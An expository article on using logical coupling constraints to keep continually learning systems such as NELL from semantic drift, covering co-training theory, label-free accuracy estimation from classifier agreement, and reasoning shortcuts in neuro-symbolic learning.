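# Consistency constraints as oversight for long-running continually learning agents

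## Continual learning, drift and coupling constraints

A continually learning machine-learning system keeps changing what it has learned while it is in use. Usually, a model is trained on a collected data set and then stays fixed until a new one replaces it. A system that learns for months or years needs more labelled examples than people can supply, so it often trains on its own earlier output. Labels then cost almost nothing, but a mistake in one round becomes training material for the next.

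Over a long run, such mistakes can change what a category means. When designers give a system the category "city", the intended concept is the ordinary idea of a city. If a few airports slip into the list, and the system then learns to recognise cities partly from airports, it has learned a different category under the old name. One proposed safeguard is to link everything the system learns by logical rules, such as "nothing is both a city and a person". A category that spreads beyond its meaning should then conflict with related categories, and software can detect the conflict without human supervision. It is an open question whether such rules can keep a learner on its intended concepts for years.

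The longest well-documented trial is the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010. The program ran around the clock, extracting facts from web pages and retraining itself on them. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen et al., 2018) reports that it had completed 1,064 rounds by July 2017. Its designers supplied hundreds of categories and relations, the rules that connect them, and about a dozen labelled examples of each category and relation.

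### Learning from one's own output

*Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2009) describes the basic procedure, called bootstrapping. People provide a few seed examples, such as "Boston" and "Paris" for the category city. The system trains a classifier on the seeds, uses it to label some unlabelled text, retrains on the seeds and its own new labels, then repeats the labelling and retraining. It learns to recognise predicates, which are either categories (city) or relations between pairs (plays for). The list of predicates and the declared links between them form the ontology. Promotion is the step that turns a candidate fact into a belief, which later rounds treat as training data.

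An early experiment by Riloff and Jones (1999), described in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, shows how this goes wrong. They tried to build a list of locations from 1,500 news articles about terrorism, starting from ten seed words such as "bolivia", "city" and "town". Their program first collected phrase patterns with a gap, like "headquartered in X". In each round it scored every pattern, picked the best unused one, and added everything that filled its gap to the list. The score was (F/N) × log₂F, where N is the number of different phrases that fill the gap and F is the number of those that already match the list.

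The first pattern correctly added "san miguel" and "chapare region" as locations. The fifth pattern was "shot in X". Five of its twelve fillers matched known locations, including a town the program had itself added two rounds earlier, so the program accepted the other seven as locations too. Because people are also shot in parts of the body, these included "head", "back" and "left side".

The scoring rule explains why, as Riloff and Jones put it, "a few bad entries can quickly infect the dictionary". One pattern they mention, "kidnapped in X", picks out dates as well as places. Suppose it picks out four known places and four months. Then F is 4, N is 8, and the score is ½ × 2 = 1. If the four months get onto the list, F rises to 8 and the score to 1 × 3 = 3, because everything the pattern picks out now counts as a known place. The same four errors also raise the score of every other pattern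 that tends to pick out months.

As a safeguard, they kept only the five entries that the most patterns supported, discarded everything else from the round and started again from the enlarged seed list. This slowed the decay but did not stop it. In a run on corporate web pages, 78% of the entries for "company" were right after ten of these outer rounds and 46% after fifty.

This process is called semantic drift, the gradual shift of a learned predicate away from its intended concept as errors feed further learning. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) credits the term to a 2007 paper by Curran, Murphy and Scholz. In its example, a list of women's first names takes in "Iris" and "Rose", then drifts into flowers. Both words are women's names, so an ambiguous word can start the drift without any label being wrong, and checking each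 new entry for truth would not have caught the problem at that point.

### The constraints

A learner that has only positive examples of one category has very little information about where the category ends. Coupling constraints supply some of that information by linking the outputs of two or more learned functions. Mitchell and colleagues sort NELL's constraints into five groups.

| Constraint | Rule | Example |
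|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | If x is in A, x is not in B | No beverage is an emotion |
| Subset | If x is in A, x is in B | Every beverage is a food |
| Type check | If R(x, y) holds, x is in A and y is in B | In zooInCity(x, y), x is a zoo and y a city |
| Multi-view agreement | f(x) = g(x) for two classifiers of one category | A classifier that uses the spelling of "Pittsburgh" and one that uses the words around it agree on whether it is a city |
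| Learned if-then rule | If R(x, y) and S(y, z), then T(x, z), with probability p | An athlete who plays for a team in a league plays in that league (p = 0.90) |

Mutual exclusion addresses drift most directly, because what the system accepts for one category becomes a negative example for another. In the system that Carlson and colleagues built in 2009, once "Boston" was accepted as a city, it became a negative example for "scientist", and "mayor of X" became a negative pattern for that category. The system kept a new candidate only if it occurred with at least two accepted patterns, and at least three times as often with accepted patterns as with negative ones. If "body part" had been a rival category, "head" and "back" would have counted against "shot in X" in the terrorism articles. They would have passed without such a rival, so the protection depends on which categories the designers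 thought to include.

The rule is also not quite true. In *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, Murphy and Curran test a strict version in which each word can belong to only one class. They concede that this assumption is "clearly false", because nationalities and languages, for example, share many words. They keep it because it reduces errors so well, even though it discards many good words that are picked up for two classes at once. NELL is more lenient. Its designers can override an exclusion, so "apple" can be both a food and a company. Such exceptions are correct, but each one removes a check that could keep one category from spreading into another.

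Type checks link relations and categories in both directions. The 2009 system accepted a pair as an instance of ceoOf only if it had classified one member as a person and the other as a company. After accepting a pair, it also added the two names to its person and company categories, so a false pair that passed the check could add a false member to each.

Multi-view agreement needs classifiers that rely on different evidence. If two classifiers each err on one phrase in ten, and their errors are independent, both will err on the same phrase only one time in a hundred. For this reason, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) made uncorrelated errors a design principle of NELL in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. Correlated errors coincide more often, and classifiers that all retrain on one shared store of beliefs can learn the same errors from it.

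The if-then rules differ from the other four because NELL derives them itself, by looking for regularities in the facts it has already accepted. One of the better rules, with an estimated probability of 0.95, is that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball. Another, at 0.62, would have classed any media company that was also a blog as a newspaper in New York, and a person rejected it during the first run. A constraint that a system derives from its own beliefs can be no sounder than those beliefs, so drift can in principle affect the rules that are supposed to detect it.

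### Filters and penalties

Hard constraints allow no violations, while soft constraints penalize them, and strong evidence can outweigh the penalty. Mitchell and colleagues write all five groups of constraints as hard logic but explain that NELL uses them mainly as soft constraints. A rule that holds nine times in ten would be difficult to use as a hard constraint.

Constraints can also act at different points in the learning loop, for example by filtering candidate facts before they are promoted to beliefs. In the version of NELL that Carlson and colleagues described in 2010, the Knowledge Integrator received candidate facts from several extraction programs. It promoted a fact if one program gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several programs proposed it with less confidence. It rejected a category for a phrase that already belonged to a mutually exclusive category, and a relation whose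 arguments were not at least candidates for the right types. Because this filter was hard and that version never withdrew a belief, the order in which facts arrived mattered. If a city was first promoted as a person, it would keep that label and the filter would reject the correct one. Later versions could delete beliefs.

The alternative is to put the constraint into training itself. In general form, the system then minimises

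errors on labelled examples + λ × violations on unlabelled examples,

where the weight λ sets the price of a violation. If the classifier for "city" and the classifier for "person" both give a high score to the same unlabelled phrase, training pushes at least one of the scores down. Carlson (2010), in *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning*, tried both approaches, filtering the labels that pattern-based extractors produced and, in separate experiments, penalising breaches of mutual exclusion in the training of logistic regression classifiers. The practical difference is that a filter does nothing directly to a classifier that has begun to drift. The classifier goes on proposing wrong members and the filter goes on rejecting those it can recognise, with the benefit arriving only later, through a cleaner set of training examples. A penalty changes the classifier. It can also change the wrong one,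 because a clash between "city" and "person" does not reveal which of the two has moved.

### The formal problem

Mitchell and colleagues define a never-ending learning problem as a pair (L, C), where L is a set of learning tasks and C is a set of coupling constraints among their solutions.

Each task Lᵢ in L is a triple ⟨Tᵢ, Pᵢ, Eᵢ⟩. The performance task Tᵢ is a pair ⟨Xᵢ, Yᵢ⟩, the inputs and possible outputs of the function the system has to learn. The performance metric Pᵢ gives each candidate function a score, and the best function is the one with the highest score. Eᵢ is the experience the system learns from. For NELL's "city" task, Xᵢ is the set of noun phrases (in one of the views, such as spelling or surrounding words), Yᵢ is yes or no, and Pᵢ is accuracy. Eᵢ includes the dozen or so seed examples, some labels that people contributed later, NELL's own current beliefs and a very large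 amount of unlabelled text.

Each constraint in C is a pair ⟨φₖ, Vₖ⟩. Vₖ lists, by number, the tasks that the constraint connects, such as the "city" and "person" tasks. φₖ maps the solutions to those tasks to a real number that measures how far they satisfy the constraint, so constraints can be soft or hard. They can also apply to tasks that don't involve text. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns one function for choosing actions and another for predicting their results. The constraint requires the first function to choose the actions that, according to the second, best lead to the goal.

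A learning agent for the problem (L, C) produces a sequence of solutions over time. The hope is that later solutions both score better on the metrics Pᵢ and satisfy C more fully. NELL had over 4,100 tasks and more than a million constraints. When people added a category, they named its parent and the categories it excluded, but most exclusions were inherited from more general categories, and NELL supplied the if-then rules itself.

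The constraints can be treated as a form of oversight because they take little human effort. Human reviewers can perhaps check a few hundred beliefs a week, while a rule that someone wrote in an afternoon applies to every candidate in every round for as long as the program runs. Carlson and colleagues, who built NELL, did not assume that this would be enough. In 2010 they already planned for a person to spend 10 to 15 minutes a day helping to keep the system on track.

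### Consistency and correctness

Computing Pᵢ requires someone who knows which phrases really are cities, while computing φₖ requires only the system's own outputs. Constraint checks can therefore run unattended, but they don't measure whether the outputs are true.

The problem predates NELL. Carlson and colleagues complained in 2009 that ordinary bootstrapping tends to produce results that are "internally consistent, but nevertheless incorrect". A list of locations can be full of months and still be consistent, because the patterns support the entries and the entries support the patterns. Coupling adds other categories that can contradict the list, so wrong entries are less likely to be consistent by accident, but it still only tests whether the things the system has learned agree with each other.

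Mitchell and colleagues write that an autonomous learner "can never truly perceive whether it is correct"; at best it can detect that it is consistent with itself. When NELL infers a fact by one of its rules and then finds the same fact in text, the rule and the reading may both be right, or they may both be wrong in ways that agree, and NELL cannot distinguish the two cases. Mitchell and colleagues still recommend building the learner to become more consistent over time, since consistency is what it can measure.

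This approach assumes that consistency and correctness rise together. Mitchell and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of which conditions guarantee that "an increasingly consistent learning agent is also an increasingly correct agent". A dozen seed examples fix part of each concept's meaning, and the constraints rule out many of the ways the rest could drift. But some drift violates no constraint. If "city" comes to include airports and the ontology has no airport category, for example, the rule that nothing is both a city and a person is still satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues cite one step towards an answer, a method for estimating the accuracy of several classifiers using only the rate at which they agree.

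## When agreement between learners shows that they are right

Mitchell and colleagues leave open the question of when a more consistent learner is also more correct. Theorists studied this question before NELL, first for two classifiers that use different evidence about the same examples. Every theorem that infers accuracy from the classifiers' agreement has to assume something about how their mistakes are related.

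### Two views of one example

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) used co-training to recognise the home pages of university courses. A web page offers two kinds of evidence, or views: the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages. Co-training trains one classifier on each view. In every round, each classifier labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about, and both retrain on the enlarged set of labelled pages.

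They tried this on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, starting with 12 labelled pages and adding eight self-labelled pages a round for 30 rounds. Together, the two classifiers had an error rate of 11.1% on test pages when trained on the 12 labels alone, and 5.0% after co-training. Always answering "not a course page" would have been wrong 22% of the time. Most of the gain was in the page classifier, whose error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, while the link classifier's only fell from 12.4% to 11.6%. This was a short run on one category, so it is weak evidence about years of self-training, but it shows that the idea can work.

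The theory behind it has two assumptions. The first, sufficiency, is that either view alone determines the correct label. Two pages with the same text or the same link words must then have the same label. Chains of these matches connect pages into groups, and labelling one page gives the label of its whole group. If there are k groups, even a learner that just memorises labels needs only on the order of k/ε labelled pages to reach an error rate of ε, however many pages there are.

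The conditional independence assumption is that, once the correct label is known, the words on a page carry no further information about the words in its links. With this added assumption, Blum and Mitchell proved that co-training can turn a weak initial rule into an arbitrarily accurate classifier using only unlabelled data. The proof also requires an algorithm that can learn the concept from randomly mislabelled examples.

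Suppose the initial rule is that any page containing "handouts" is a course page, and that the word appears on 30% of course pages and 5% of other pages. The link classifier can train on the rule's outputs as labels. Many of these labels are wrong, but under conditional independence the wrongly labelled pages have the same mix of link words as other pages of their true class, so with enough pages the mistakes average out. The theorem only requires that the two error rates (here 70% of course pages missed and 5% of other pages wrongly accepted) add up to less than 100%.

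Suppose pages about workshops also tend to offer handouts, and links to them often contain the word "workshop". The link classifier will learn that "workshop" indicates a course. It will then accept more workshop pages as courses, and the page classifier will retrain on them. More data won't correct this, because the mistakes follow a pattern that appears in both views. The two classifiers can end up agreeing fully on a category of "courses and workshops".

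Conditional independence is a strong enough assumption to rule this out. Blum and Mitchell note in a footnote that, under this assumption, only four labellings of the examples let the two views always agree: the correct one, its exact reverse, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. They say their theorem can be read as showing why the assumption is "not really so plausible after all".

Conditional independence is no more plausible for NELL's categories. The label "not a city" covers airports, people and months, and each of these has its own typical names and surrounding words. Spelling and context are therefore correlated among phrases that are not cities, and the correlation follows the same groups that a category tends to drift into. A spelling classifier and a context classifier could therefore agree perfectly on "city or airport".

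### How disagreement limits error

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) derives a limit on the error rate from an observed rate of agreement, which Blum and Mitchell's theorem does not do. Like that theorem, it assumes conditional independence. Its classifiers may abstain, and the error rate covers only the cases a classifier labels.

Take all the phrases that a context classifier labels "city", and let d be the share of them to which a spelling classifier gives a different label. If the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error, and d is below one half for every label, then

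error rate of the spelling classifier on true cities ≤ d / (1 − 2d).

Dasgupta and colleagues show that at least a fraction 1 − 2d of the phrases that the context classifier labels "city" are cities. By independence, the spelling classifier errs on these cities at its usual rate for cities. Each of those errors is a disagreement, so the usual rate multiplied by 1 − 2d cannot exceed d. A disagreement rate of 5% therefore limits this error rate to 5.6%, but a disagreement rate of 20% limits it only to 33%.

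Two classifiers that both called every city "not a city", and everything else a city, would agree just as well as two correct ones. The guarantee therefore holds only up to a swap of the labels. NELL's seed examples can provide the few labelled examples needed to rule out the swap, but they can't make the independence assumption true. Dasgupta and colleagues describe that assumption as "at best only approximately true in practice" and suggest, as future work, a bound that tolerates a small amount of dependence between the views.

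The bound describes two classifiers at one moment, so it does not cover a continually learning system that is retrained for years on shared beliefs. The disagreement rate falls when the classifiers improve, but it also falls when they learn each other's mistakes, so someone who watches only that rate cannot tell which has happened.

### From agreement to logical constraints

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, extend the theory from agreement between two views to any constraint that software can check one example at a time. They give each candidate classifier a compatibility score between 0 and 1, averaged over the data, and call 1 minus this score its "unlabeled error rate". In co-training, this is the rate at which the two views disagree.

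Their simplest theorem covers a finite set C of candidate classifiers, one of which is correct and fully compatible. To reach an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

(1/ε)(ln |C| + ln(2/δ)) unlabelled examples and (1/ε)(ln |C′| + ln(2/δ)) labelled ones,

where C′ contains the candidates whose unlabelled error rate is at most ε. Take a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula asks for 176 unlabelled examples. If the constraint leaves only ten candidates in C′, 60 labelled examples are enough, but if it excludes none of them, the number of labels is also 176.

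So a constraint helps by eliminating candidates, and human labels are still needed to pick out the right one from those that remain. A false constraint can do harm. When two categories share many members, as nationalities and languages do, a rule that nothing can belong to both gives the correct classifiers a worse score than some incorrect ones. Balcan and Blum warn that unlabelled data could then "end up hurting rather than helping". They propose alternating between two rankings of the candidates, one based on compatibility and one fixed before seeing the data, which adds little overhead and limits the damage from a bad constraint.

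*Exploiting Ontology Structures and Unlabeled Data for Learning* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2013) applies this approach to an ontology, with NELL as its main example. The unlabelled error rate here is the share of examples that receive a forbidden combination of labels, such as both "person" and "city". Every forbidden combination contains at least one error, so this rate can never exceed the true error rate. A safeguard needs the reverse guarantee, that errors lead to violations. Mutual exclusion alone can't provide it, because classifiers that label everything a city and nothing a person never break the rule.

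Balcan and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the true error rate is at most twice the violation rate. Every example must belong to exactly one category, no category may cover more than a third of the examples (either in truth or in the predictions), and the evidence for different categories must be independent given the correct labels. A program could then estimate its own error rate to within a factor of two without any labels. The guarantee weakens when some examples belong to no category. Even with limits on how often the classifiers may accept or reject, an error rate of ε then guarantees only a violation rate on the order of ε².

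A more general theorem allows any mixture of exclusion and subset rules, as long as each category appears in at least one. It also replaces independence with a weaker condition. Given the true labels, the output of one classifier may reduce the probability of any output of another, but never to less than λ times its usual value. Full independence corresponds to λ = 1. The learner chooses classifiers that break no rule and, subject to that, press as hard as possible against the rules, for instance by accepting as many members as the exclusions allow. If such a set of classifiers is as tight as the correct one and has an error rate of at least ε, its violation rate must be at least

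α α₂ λ² ε / (4L).

Here L is the number of categories. Each category contains at least a fraction α of the examples and excludes at least a fraction α. For two linked categories, each permitted pair of labels applies to at least a fraction α₂ of the examples.

This minimum can be extremely small. With 20 categories, α and α₂ at 0.01, λ at 0.5 and an error rate of 10%, it is about three violations in a hundred million examples. Real classifiers may well break the rules far more often than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If the "city" classifier wrongly accepts only phrases that the "person" classifier always rejects, λ is zero and the minimum falls to zero. Airports could enter the city category this way.

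Balcan and colleagues also analyse an idealised version of NELL's learning loop. Each category begins with true members only. The learner then proposes several enlarged versions of a category, at least one of which adds only true members, and adopts any version that violates no exclusion rule. If the conditions of the general theorem hold and every category has an exclusion rule, the learner never adds a false member. If each enlargement covers at least a share α₁ of the examples, the process stops after at most L/α₁ steps with a total error rate of at most Lα₁.

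The proof also requires that when an enlargement adds false members, it adds a substantial number of them, comparable with the size of the whole step, because only a large mistake is certain to cause a violation. Semantic drift often begins with small mistakes, so the theorem protects a category against large wrong steps but not against slow contamination. Balcan and colleagues list removing this condition as an open problem.

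### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more direct approach is to calculate each classifier's error rate from how often it agrees with the others. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) shows that this is possible with three classifiers for the same yes-or-no question, if their errors are independent and all three do better than chance. Mitchell and colleagues cite this method as a step towards answering their question.

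Let eᵢ be the error rate of classifier i, and aᵢⱼ the rate at which classifiers i and j give the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

aᵢⱼ = (1 − eᵢ)(1 − eⱼ) + eᵢeⱼ,

which rearranges to

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ).

Software can measure the left-hand side on unlabelled data. Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to determine their error rates. An agreement rate of 0.74, for example, fits error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, but also 0 and 0.26. Three classifiers give three equations with three unknowns.

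Suppose the true error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The factors 1 − 2e are then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their products are 0.48 for classifiers 1 and 2, 0.32 for 1 and 3, and 0.24 for 2 and 3, so the observed agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. To recover the error rate of classifier 1, multiply the two products that involve it and divide by the one that doesn't:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

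The square root is 0.8, so e₁ = 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.36 for classifier 2 and 0.16 for classifier 3, so their error rates are 0.2 and 0.3. This method recovers all three error rates exactly without using any labels.

The requirement that each classifier does better than chance determines which square root to take. Error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce the same three agreement rates as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, just as swapped labels did in the work of Dasgupta and colleagues. If a category drifted so far that its classifiers were wrong more often than right, their estimated error rates would therefore still be low.

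### When the errors coincide

The calculation fails badly if some classifiers share their errors. Suppose that classifiers A and B make identical errors on 30% of the examples, while classifier C errs independently on 10%. A and B always agree, so their agreement rate is 1. C agrees with either of them when both are right (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03), which makes 0.66. The values of 2a − 1 are then 1, 0.32 and 0.32, and the formula gives

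(1 − 2e_A)² = (1 × 0.32) / 0.32 = 1, so e_A = 0,

(1 − 2e_C)² = (0.32 × 0.32) / 1 = 0.1024, so e_C = 0.34.

B gets the same estimate as A. The two poor classifiers appear perfect, and the good one appears to be wrong a third of the time. A system that relied on these estimates would ignore its best classifier and retrain on labels that are wrong 30% of the time. The estimates would not look suspicious, because all three are possible error rates for a classifier that does better than chance.

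A fourth classifier makes a partial check possible. If all four err independently, the equations imply that

(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₃₄ − 1) = (2a₁₃ − 1)(2a₂₄ − 1).

When classifiers 1 and 2 are the copies A and B, and classifiers 3 and 4 err independently, the right-hand side is only 16% of the left-hand side, so the shared errors are detectable. But if all four classifiers make identical errors, every agreement rate is 1, the equation holds, and the estimated error rate is 0 for all of them. More classifiers help only if some of them do not share the same errors.

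### Methods that relax independence

Platanios and colleagues did not expect independence to hold in practice, so their 2014 paper also offers a method that does not assume it. They treat the rate at which each group of classifiers errs together as a further unknown. Four classifiers then have 15 unknown error rates but only 11 equations from agreement, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. The method picks the solution in which the errors are closest to independent, by minimizing the sum of squared differences between each joint error rate and the product of the individual rates.

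The test covered 15 NELL categories, including "city", "person" and "river", with roughly 20,000 labelled noun phrases for each. Four classifiers used different evidence: the adjectives that occur with a phrase, the verbs, other surrounding words and phrases, and its spelling. The method used only the classifiers' outputs, and the labels were used afterwards to check its estimates. The estimated error rates differed from the true ones by an average of 0.0049, or about half a percentage point. The method also ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The exact formula, applied to three of the classifiers as if their errors were independent, was off by an average of 0.028, and some of its estimates were impossible values.

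The same data show that NELL's classifiers were far from independent, even though its designers had worked to give them different evidence. For each pair, Platanios and colleagues divided the observed rate of joint errors by the rate that independence predicts, and measured how far the ratio was from 1. The average distance was 8.18, so pairs of classifiers erred together roughly nine times as often as independent ones would have.

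Good estimates are possible despite this because joint errors can be rare in absolute terms. Suppose three classifiers each err on 3% of phrases, and each pair errs together nine times as often as independence predicts. Each pair then still errs together on only 0.8% of phrases, and the exact formula would estimate each error rate at about 2.2%. That estimate is off by less than one percentage point, but it understates the error rate by a quarter, and shared errors like these always make the classifiers look better than they are. A small average deviation can therefore be a large relative error when the classifiers are accurate.

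The relaxed method still fails on the example with the two copies. Error rates of 0, 0 and 0.34 fit the agreement rates with no dependence, so a method that favors independence will choose them over the true values. The relaxed method worked on NELL's categories because the four classifiers still differed enough. On a harder data set, where eight classifiers used brain scans to work out which passage of a novel a person was reading, the average deviation was 0.044. With only four of those classifiers it was 0.11, which is too large to help much in deciding which ones to trust.

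Two later papers, both with the main title *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, draw on information from other categories. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) use a Bayesian model that estimates error rates for many categories together, and they report estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on two data sets. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) add the logical constraints. Their method treats agreement as evidence that classifiers are right, and a broken constraint as proof that at least one of them is wrong. In experiments on four data sets, they found the constraints useful for estimating accuracy.

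Constraints between categories can expose errors that classifiers share. If every "city" classifier accepts an airport, their agreement rate does not reveal the mistake. But a "building" classifier may also accept the airport, and a rule that nothing can be both a city and a building then provides evidence against the "city" classifiers. This works only if the classifiers for the rival category have not drifted in a way that avoids the conflict.

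Mitchell and colleagues report the 2014 result for the 15 categories as an average deviation of less than 0.01. They describe the method as a key part of a self-evaluation component for NELL, which they had not yet built when their paper appeared in 2018. Carnegie Mellon University's *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), the final report on a research contract that funded NELL, also says the team planned to add the method. So for at least its first seven years, NELL retrained on its own beliefs without continually estimating how often its classifiers were wrong.

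## When wrong concepts satisfy every constraint

The theorems about independent errors concern how often mistakes break a constraint, but some kinds of mistakes never break one, no matter how many the learner makes. Suppose a learner has sorted noun phrases into three non-overlapping groups, and the ontology has three mutually exclusive categories: person, city and beverage. The exclusion rules don't determine which group gets which name. All six (3 × 2 × 1) ways of giving each group a different name satisfy the rules, including the one that puts people under "city", cities under "beverage" and beverages under "person".

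A type check can determine which name belongs to which group if it involves a relation with a fixed meaning. Suppose someone supplies a correct list of pairs for bornIn, such as (Mozart, Salzburg), and the ontology requires a person in first place and a city in second. The group with Mozart must then be "person", the group with Salzburg must be "city", and the third must be "beverage". But NELL also learns its relations. A learner that calls beverages "city" can still pass the type check if the pairs it has learned for bornIn actually link people to what they drink, because the errors in the category and the relation are then consistent with each other.

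NELL's seed examples make a complete swap like this unlikely, but a category can keep its seeds and still acquire the wrong boundary.

A reasoning shortcut is a learned set of concepts that satisfies every constraint and every training label but differs from the intended concepts. Most research on them concerns neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts in an input such as an image, and fixed logical rules derive an answer from those concepts. People usually label the answers but not the concepts, so the network must learn the concepts from the rules.

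### How rules leave room for wrong concepts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops at the right times, so more training on when to stop won't correct the mistake. It becomes dangerous when an autonomous ambulance reuses the network with an extra rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency.

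They also show how to count the possible shortcuts. Let α be a function that maps each combination of true concepts to the combination the network reports. α fits the training data if the rules give the same answer for α(g) as for g, for every combination g in the data. The correct function, α(g) = g, always fits, and every other function that fits is a shortcut.

In one task, the input has three bits and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. Each answer is right for four of the eight possible combinations of bits. A network that reads the three bits together can therefore map each input to any of the four combinations that give the right answer, so 4⁸ = 65,536 functions fit the data, and only one of them is correct. Collecting more data would not help, because the training data already contain every possible input. But if one small network reads each bit separately, it can only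 copy the bit, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1, and only copying gives the right answer every time.

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on this task until they had 30 accurate models of each kind. All 90 had learned a shortcut. When they forced the systems to treat the concepts separately, none learned a shortcut. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of models had learned shortcuts, and the same change reduced that share to zero.

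Processing the digits separately did not ensure that the systems learned them correctly when the training data left out many digit pairs. With only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, the three systems had F1 scores of 85% to 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits. (The F1 score combines precision with the share of true cases found.) On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71% on the correct action and 39% on the concepts behind it. Training on concept labels raised the concept score to 61% but lowered the action score to 68%.

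Another experiment supports the idea behind NELL's design. The systems saw three pairs of digits, and their F1 score on the digits rose from zero when they learned only the sums to at least 98% when they learned sums and products together. Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks with shared concepts is equivalent to training on one task that combines all their rules. Each additional relation that uses "city" can therefore eliminate wrong versions of the category that break the new rule.

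### Swaps and symmetries

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask when a set of constraints rules out all but the intended concepts. In their simplest example, a network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The constraints are n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

If each output must stand for a different digit, n₀ can be any of the four, which determines n₃. Then n₁ can be either of the two remaining digits, which determines n₂. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid one-to-one mappings. One is the intended mapping (0, 1, 2, 3), and the other seven, such as (0, 2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0), are shortcuts.

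Now suppose a person specifies that n₁ is 1. Then n₂ must be 2, and n₀ and n₃ must be 0 and 3 in either order, so two one-to-one mappings remain. Takemura and colleagues say in their introduction that four remain, but that is right only if two outputs may share a digit, as in (1, 1, 2, 2). A worked example later in their paper also leaves two mappings.

Takemura and colleagues trace these shortcuts to symmetry. The digits 1 and 2 play the same role in the constraints, so swapping them throughout a valid mapping gives another valid mapping. A natural safeguard is to require that swapping any two labels makes a valid mapping invalid. They call this the discrimination property and prove that it is necessary for only one mapping to be valid, since any swap produces a different mapping.

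Ruling out every swap of two labels is not enough to rule out wrong concepts, however. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the constraint is that each is one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two labels in (0, 1, 2) breaks the constraint, but shifting all three gives (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which both satisfy it. Someone who checked an ontology only by asking whether pairs of categories, such as "city" and "person", could change places would miss a rotation among three.

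Proving that a set of constraints allows no shortcuts is hard in general because it means ruling out every alternative, whereas a single valid alternative shows that a shortcut exists. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of constraints rules out all shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every set. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair from a list of candidate fixes is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and their program took about half a second on problems with up to 21 outputs, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

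### Repair by labelling

When the program finds a shortcut, a repair algorithm picks an output where the shortcut differs from the intended mapping and adds a constraint that sets this output to its intended label. It repeats this until no shortcuts are left, eliminating at least one per round, so k shortcuts need at most k rounds. In the four-digit example, two rounds are enough. Each added constraint is formally a constraint, but a human has to supply the label it contains, because someone has to know what the output should mean.

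The same paper puts limits on how many labels a person must provide. If there are k shortcuts and r possible labels, a learner that chooses its questions well needs at least

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉ labels,

and never more than the number of outputs on which the valid mappings disagree. For the four digits, the limits are 2 and 4. Asking about n₀ leaves two candidates, and asking about n₁ leaves one.

This is encouraging for a system that has only swapped some names, but a category can also drift. If "city" has come to include airports, most of its members are still cities, so a person who sees a typical one will confirm the name. The bounds assume that each output stands for one concept, so they don't show how many labels it takes to find a wrong boundary.

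Takemura and colleagues applied both programs to eight benchmarks. Four involve arithmetic with handwritten digits (the MNIST tasks), two involve coloured shapes (CLE4EVR and Kandinsky), and two involve driving (BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA).

| Benchmark | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Outputs fixed by the repair algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
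| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

Requiring a one-to-one mapping removed all the shortcuts in only two of the eight tasks. On the digit tasks, one or two labels removed the remaining shortcuts. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, shortcuts remained until the algorithm had fixed every output, so a person would have had to label everything. A smarter choice of outputs might need fewer labels. The tests on shapes and driving also used only two to eight invented samples to represent each rule, and a full training set would rule out more shortcuts.

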